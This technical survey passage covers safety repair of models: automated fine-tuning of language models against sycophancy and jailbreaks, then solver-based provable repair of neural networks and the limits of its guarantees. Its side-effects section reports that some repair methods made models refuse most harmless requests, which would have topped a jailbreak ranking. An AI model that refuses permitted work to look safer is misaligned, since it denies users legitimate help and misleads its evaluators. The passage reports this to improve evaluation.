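The training objective also matters. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to plain supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to writing a better answer and training on it. The best result closed 4.5% of the gap when training data was unrestricted and 6.0% when it was public, compared with 26.4% when the agents could use any method. In both supervised fine-tuning runs, the model improved a lot on a benchmark about giving feedback but hardly at all on one about personal disputes. Allowing one more term in the loss,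 which trains the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7%. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures may not replicate, but the difference is large.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also automated the procedure. Its agent lowered failure rates on the problems it targeted, which were sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, and did better on them than baselines that do not adapt to the model's failures.

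### Side effects and later training

The easiest way for a language model to look safer is to refuse more requests. In the single-benchmark jailbreak runs, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for the accepted ones, so without this check the models that refused too much would have topped the ranking. One method left the model complying with 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

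The checks on general ability were looser. A method failed only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, and the samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop is statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten, even though some of the methods share a starting model.

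In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts than the smaller experiments are, because Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score itself and the early version had already had some training on alignment data.

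Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which released models often go through. There is reason to doubt that they do, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites work in which fine-tuning on innocuous, general-purpose data partly removed a model's safety training. A prompt that passed its tests after a repair needs retesting whenever the weights change, even if the new training data has nothing to do with safety.

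## Repair methods that give guarantees, and what they cover

When a small network must satisfy an exactly stated property, engineers can write the property as a list of constraints on the new weights and use a solver to look for weights that satisfy them all. Any weights the solver returns are guaranteed to satisfy the property. A complete solver, given enough time, fails only if no such weights exist. Developers of language models have to rely on tests instead, because nobody can write "harmless answer" as a formula.

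Searching directly for weights that make a network safe on every input is too hard in general. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) tries this with a method that works on networks with up to a few hundred parameters. Verifying a network with fixed weights is already NP-complete, and the paper places the search for safe weights one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. The unknown weights of one layer also multiply those of the next, and the standard algorithm for such constraints takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

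Practical methods usually change a single layer, so that no unknowns multiply each other, and many cover only a finite set of inputs. Under these restrictions, repairing the last layer is easy. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that no ReLU follows that layer, so finding the best repair there is an ordinary quadratic program. Earlier layers are harder to repair because their weights also affect which units are on.

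### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network. For inputs between 0 and 2, it computes

$$N(x) = -\sigma(x) + \sigma(x - 1).$$

The second ReLU switches on at $x = 1$, so the output falls from 0 to −1 and then stays at −1. If the weight on $x$ in the second unit rises from 1 to 2, the unit computes $\sigma(2x - 1)$, and the output now rises above $x = 1$. But the unit also switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, which changes the output between 0.5 and 1. The same weight controls both the output within a linear region and the position of the region's boundary. As the weight varies, the output at a fixed input changes linearly until a unit switches on or off, then changes linearly at a different rate. With many units and many inputs, a solver would have to handle an enormous number of combinations of on and off units.

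Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this with a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original. The first copy keeps its weights and only determines which units are on. The second copy computes the output using the first copy's on/off pattern. Before the repair, the decoupled network behaves exactly like the original. The repair changes one layer of the second copy. Since the on/off pattern stays fixed, the output at any given input is a linear function of the changes.

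Suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at $x = 0.5$ and between −0.2 and 0 at $x = 1.5$. The original network outputs −0.5 and −1. Let $\Delta_2$ be the change to the first unit's weight, $\Delta_3$ the change to the second unit's weight and $\Delta_4$ the change to its bias. ($\Delta_1$ belongs to a third unit, which is off for positive inputs.) The solver has to satisfy

$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2 \le -0.8,$$

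$$-0.2 \le 1.5\,(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4 - 1 \le 0.$$

The condition at $x = 0.5$ requires $\Delta_2$ to be at least 0.6. With $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, the condition at $x = 1.5$ requires $1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$ to be at least 1.7. Setting $\Delta_3 = \Delta_4 = 0.68$ achieves this and keeps the largest change as small as possible. If the solver minimises the sum of the changes instead, it leaves $\Delta_4$ at zero and sets $\Delta_3$ to about 1.13.

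This is a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. If it has no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can repair all the points. An ordinary network might still be repairable in the same layer, because changing its weights can also switch units on or off. The method works for smooth activation functions such as tanh as well as for ReLUs. For a smooth function, the second copy replaces the curve with its tangent line at the value the first copy computed.

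The repaired network's output can jump at the old boundaries. In the original example, the output is −1 on both sides of $x = 1$. After the repair with 0.6 and 0.68, it approaches −1.6 from the left and −0.24 from the right. Majd and colleagues reject the method for robot control because a tiny change in a sensor reading could cause a sudden movement. Only the version of the method for whole regions has a dimension limit, and that limit applies to the region, not to the network's input. The version for points repaired SqueezeNet, which takes photographs as input and has 727,626 parameters. Majd and colleagues confuse the two versions when they write that the method cannot handle networks with more than three inputs.

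With all 752 photographs in the repair set, repairing SqueezeNet's best layer took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Plain fine-tuning took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered it by 13.4 to 15.4 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the solver's advantage, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer by its accuracy on those same ordinary images. Repairing all ten layers in sequence took more than four hours.

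### Letting the solver switch units

NNRepLayer, the solver-based method in Majd and colleagues' prosthesis study, keeps an ordinary network and lets the repair change which units are on. For every repair sample and every ReLU from the repaired layer onwards, it adds a variable $\phi$ that can only be 0 or 1. Let $z$ be the unit's input, which lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, and let $h$ be its output. The constraints are

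$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\phi, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - \phi).$$

The constraints allow only $h = z$ when $\phi = 1$ and only $h = 0$ when $\phi = 0$. The solver therefore chooses the weights and the on/off states together, and the constraints keep the two consistent. Zero-one variables can also express "or", which a linear program cannot. NNRepLayer uses them to enforce the forbidden band for the ankle angle, which requires the output to be below 1 degree or above 3.

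NNRepLayer minimises the squared error on the training data plus the largest weight change. Limiting the weight change alone would not protect the network's ordinary behaviour, because a small change to a weight can have a large effect. For example, raising a weight by 0.01 shifts the unit's input by 1 if the weight multiplies a value of 100.

The zero-one variables make the problem much harder, since each one can double the number of cases. The prosthesis network has 32 units in its last hidden layer, so repairing that layer on 150 samples requires 4,800 of these variables. The average repair took between two and eight minutes, depending on the constraint. Repairing only the output layer would require none of them, but that repair problem had no solution for two of the three constraints.

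Majd and colleagues also tried a network with 256 units per hidden layer and 1,000 repair samples. They stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best weights it had found. Better weights might exist, but these still satisfied the constraint on every repair sample, because the solver accepts only weights that do.

Restricting the repair to a few units saves time. Changing only ten units in a layer of 64 took 30 minutes instead of six hours, and the resulting objective value was within 7% of the full repair's. However, Majd and colleagues seem to have identified those ten units by first solving a version of the full repair, and some randomly chosen groups of units allowed no repair.

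NNRepLayer's guarantee covers only the repair samples, unless it runs in a loop with a verifier and that loop stops.

### From points to regions

A decoupled network can also satisfy a property on infinitely many inputs. Where no unit switches, the network is linear, so its output at any point of a flat-sided region is a weighted average of its outputs at the corners. If the set of allowed outputs is convex and contains the outputs at all the corners, it therefore contains the outputs for the whole region. Sotoudeh and Thakur's polytope repair cuts the input region along the boundaries where units switch, lists the corners of all the pieces and applies point repair to them. This works because the repair never moves the boundaries, so the network stays linear on each piece.

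In the example above, suppose the original network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The boundary at 1 cuts this interval in two, so the corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The solver must treat 1 as two corners because the repaired network's output may jump there. Changing $\Delta_2$ to −0.2 is enough. The output is then −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 on both sides of 1, and −0.7 at 1.5, so the property holds on the whole interval.

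The number of pieces limits this method. It should grow roughly as $m^n$ for a network with $m$ units and a region with $n$ dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives about 90,000 pieces in two dimensions and more than two trillion in five. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only for lines and planes, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the eighth property's five-dimensional input region.

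The ACAS Xu repair took 21 seconds and caused no errors on 5,466 test points that the network had classified correctly. It also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples that were not in the repair set. The other 290 remained, which is consistent with the guarantee because it covers only the ten repaired slices. Slices have no thickness, so together they take up none of the volume of a five-dimensional box.

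On the foggy digits, the guarantee covered every fog density along 100 lines. The table shows how well the repaired networks did on other images, compared with networks that were simply fine-tuned on points from the same lines.

| Method | Accuracy on other foggy digits | Accuracy lost on ordinary digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 19.5% | – | – |
| Polytope repair, last layer | 65.5% | 5.9 points | 18 seconds |
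| Polytope repair, second-to-last layer | 62.4% | 2.4 points | 11 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, step size 0.05 | 57.2% | 31.4 points | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, step size 0.01 | 79.5% | 3.2 points | 2 seconds |

Fine-tuning with the smaller step size did best on new foggy digits but guaranteed nothing on the lines. With the larger step size, it ruined the network's ordinary performance. The solver has no step size to choose. Its guarantee did not make the network better on fog in general, but an engineer who needs every fog density on those 100 lines to be safe has to use the solver or a verifier.

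### Patches and fixed activation patterns

REASSURE, which Fu and Li published in 2022, repairs the linear region around each faulty input. It adds a small patch network that corrects the output in that region and a support network that switches the patch off elsewhere. The guarantee covers every input in the same linear region as a known failure, but only for ReLU networks.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, compare REASSURE to a look-up table because it changes almost nothing outside the patched regions. They tested REASSURE, the decoupled method, APRNN (which preserves the network's architecture) and their own method, ProRepair, on handwritten digits with 15 kinds of distortion. For each kind, every method had to repair a network with 100 units per layer on 100 images, and all four succeeded each time. The table gives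 averages over the 15 kinds.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on other distorted digits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 |
| Decoupled network | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5 |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 2 |

REASSURE fully preserved the network's ordinary accuracy, but it took half an hour and did almost nothing to fix similar failures. The method might be acceptable for correcting a few known regions and leaving everything else unchanged, but it is nearly worthless to someone who sees the known failures as a sample of many others.

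APRNN, by Tao and colleagues (2023), produces an ordinary network with no second copy and no patches. To repair a region, it requires every unit to have the same on/off state at all the region's corners. The network is then linear across the region, so enforcing the property at the corners is enough. A box in which $k$ inputs vary has $2^k$ corners, or 65,536 for 16 inputs. Ma and colleagues report that a repair of this size led to a linear program with over a billion coefficients, which took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory.

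In tests on digit classifiers, APRNN failed on two of 20 regions with 16 varying pixels, and in the worst successful case it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. With fewer than ten varying pixels, accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. For the ACAS Xu property $\varphi_2$, the input box is far too large to have a single on/off pattern. APRNN repaired only 8 of 36 networks, even after the box was cut into more than 500 parts. All these figures come from developers of a competing method, but APRNN's design is limited by the number of corners, which grows exponentially with the number of varying inputs.

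In 2024, Zhe Tao and Aditya Thakur proposed parametric linear relaxation, which avoids enumerating the region's corners. The method computes upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region, expressed in terms of the new parameters in a form that a linear programming solver can handle. The solver then chooses parameters that bring both bounds inside the allowed set. The true outputs lie between the bounds, so the property holds everywhere in the region. The size of the problem grows polynomially with the network instead of exponentially with the number of inputs. But the bounds are wider than the true range of outputs, so the method may find no repair even when one exists.

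### Working backwards from the allowed outputs

Ma and colleagues suspect that repairing the last few layers does so much damage because those layers determine the network's decisions on all inputs. ProRepair changes only the earlier layers, which turn the input into an internal list of numbers called features. The *preimage* of the allowed outputs is the set of all features that the later layers map to an allowed output. If the earlier layers map a faulty input into the preimage, the output is safe.

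Nobody can compute the whole preimage of a large network, so ProRepair looks for one small box inside it:

1. It puts a box around the faulty input's current features and computes linear bounds on what the later layers can output for anything in the box.
2. If the bounds do not prove the whole box safe, it moves the centre to the point in the box where the bounds predict the smallest violation, and tries again.
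3. Once it has a safe box, it trains the earlier layers by gradient descent to bring the features to the centre of the box. An input whose features come within the box's radius of the centre is provably safe.

To repair a region, ProRepair uses similar bounds on the whole network to estimate the worst input, repairs that input and checks the region. If the check fails, it halves the region along the dimension with the highest product of width and estimated effect on the output, then repeats the process on each half.

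ProRepair uses gradient descent, so it isn't guaranteed to succeed. It returns a network only after a verifier has proved the property on every part of the region. It reports failure if the features never reach their boxes or if there are more than 10,000 parts, though a repair may still exist.

It nevertheless repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks for $\varphi_2$, each in at most 21 seconds. The linear bounds alone could not settle some hard cases, so Ma and colleagues occasionally ran a complete verifier. They don't report how well the repaired networks preserve the original advisories, so the 36 proofs don't show that the networks are still useful. SpecRepair repaired fewer networks, but its tests compared their advisories with the original ones.

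ProRepair also handles regions with many more dimensions. On CIFAR10, it repaired all 50 regions in which 40 inputs could vary and 41 of 50 in which 160 could. On MNIST, it repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels could vary, but only by 0.001 each, compared with 0.03 in SpecRepair's regions on the same dataset. Ma and colleagues say the verifier limits ProRepair because it has to run repeatedly and its bounds get looser as the region grows.

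### Retraining first and proving afterwards

Retraining followed by verification divides the work as ProRepair does, using training to find candidate weights and a verifier to prove them safe. This usually takes less computation than having a solver search for the weights, because the verifier only has to show that one fixed network has no counterexample.

Yang and colleagues built such a loop around exact reachability analysis. Their verifier passes the whole input region through the network as a flat-sided shape. Whenever the shape spans a ReLU's switching point, the verifier cuts it in two there. It then traces all the unsafe outputs back to the inputs that produced them, which gives the complete set of counterexamples. The next round of training uses representative ones. The loop stops when the network is safe and its performance is above a threshold.

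They report that this repaired every network they tried, including collision-avoidance controllers and a controller that lands a simulated rocket, with a negligible loss of performance. Training here can change every layer, not just one. But $n$ ReLUs can cut the region into as many as $2^n$ pieces. Yang and colleagues discard pieces that a quick approximation shows to be safe, which made the analysis about five times faster and halved its memory use. In the worst case, the number of pieces is still exponential in $n$.

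If the verifier returns no answer, as happened with ERAN on two of SpecRepair's ACAS Xu networks, the engineer has no proof even if the network is safe. A solver that enforces the property while choosing the weights avoids this problem, but it may fail to produce a network. On $\varphi_2$, the methods that train first and verify afterwards succeeded more often: SpecRepair repaired 28 of 33 networks and ProRepair all 36, while the solver-based APRNN repaired 8 of 36. The solver has the advantage on a finite set of points, where checking only requires running the network on each point. The hard part is then finding weights that pass, as with the ACAS Xu network that became worse over 78 minutes of fine-tuning.

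At each step, certified training computes bounds on everything the network could output over a region of inputs and lowers the worst loss that these bounds allow. If the final bounds lie inside the set of allowed outputs, the safety property holds for the whole region. Cohen and Stricman describe a method that adds a safety term of this kind to the ordinary loss. The property is proved once the term reaches zero, but training isn't guaranteed to reduce it that far.

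The bounds also get looser from layer to layer. For example, when $x$ is between 0 and 1, $\sigma(x) - \sigma(x)$ is always zero, but a simple method that bounds each term separately gives a range from −1 to 1. A network trained against loose bounds has to avoid violations that could never happen. Yang and colleagues warn that for large regions or complex networks, this can greatly reduce accuracy.

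### What the guarantees leave out

A solver enforces the formula it receives, even if the formula is wrong. Ma and colleagues illustrate a safety requirement with the rule that a collision-avoidance network should advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and slow, and they write this as a condition that clear of conflict must have the highest score. This is correct for a classifier in which the highest score wins, but in the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues studied, the lowest score wins. A solver given this formula would make clear of conflict the worst-ranked advisory in every such encounter, which $\varphi_2$ forbids, and the repair would still come with a valid proof. The formula is only an illustration, and the repair experiments concerned $\varphi_2$ itself.

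The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the stated set, where a provable repair can make the network much less accurate. Ma and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with backdoors, which an attacker creates by tampering with the training so that a hidden pattern in an image triggers a wrong answer. Each method had to correct the classifier's answers on 50 images that contained the pattern. On one CIFAR10 classifier, the decoupled method corrected all 50, as its theorem guarantees, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.5% to 13.8%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. ProRepair kept accuracy on ordinary images at 88.8%. It also correctly classified 74.3% of other images with the pattern, compared with 22.7% for the decoupled method.

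The damage depends heavily on the network and the attack. On a different CIFAR10 classifier with another kind of pattern, the decoupled method lost only 1.2 percentage points, while ProRepair lost 3.1. The proof would be the same whether the damage was small or severe, so an engineer still needs ordinary test data to check whether a repair has ruined the network.

Finally, the theorems assume exact arithmetic. Majd and colleagues state this assumption, claiming that their solutions are optimal "assuming no numerical errors". Solvers usually accept solutions that violate the constraints slightly, often by around one part in a million, and the deployed network may round numbers differently from the solver. Minimal repairs are especially vulnerable to these errors because they change the weights no more than necessary. In the worked example, the repaired outputs are exactly −0.8 and −0.2, the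 limits the property allows, so even a tiny rounding error in the wrong direction violates it.

This may have happened in one of Ma and colleagues' tests. For one backdoored classifier, their table shows that the decoupled method corrected only 98% of the repair set, or 49 of 50 images, although its theorem guarantees all of them. A software fault could also explain the uncorrected image. Either way, running the repaired network on the 50 images reveals the problem within seconds.

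When a guarantee covers a whole region of inputs, no finite number of runs can replace the proof. An engineer can instead tighten the limits by more than the largest possible rounding error, for example by requiring an output of at most −0.81 where the property allows −0.8. The solver may then find no repair, even though one exists for the original limits.
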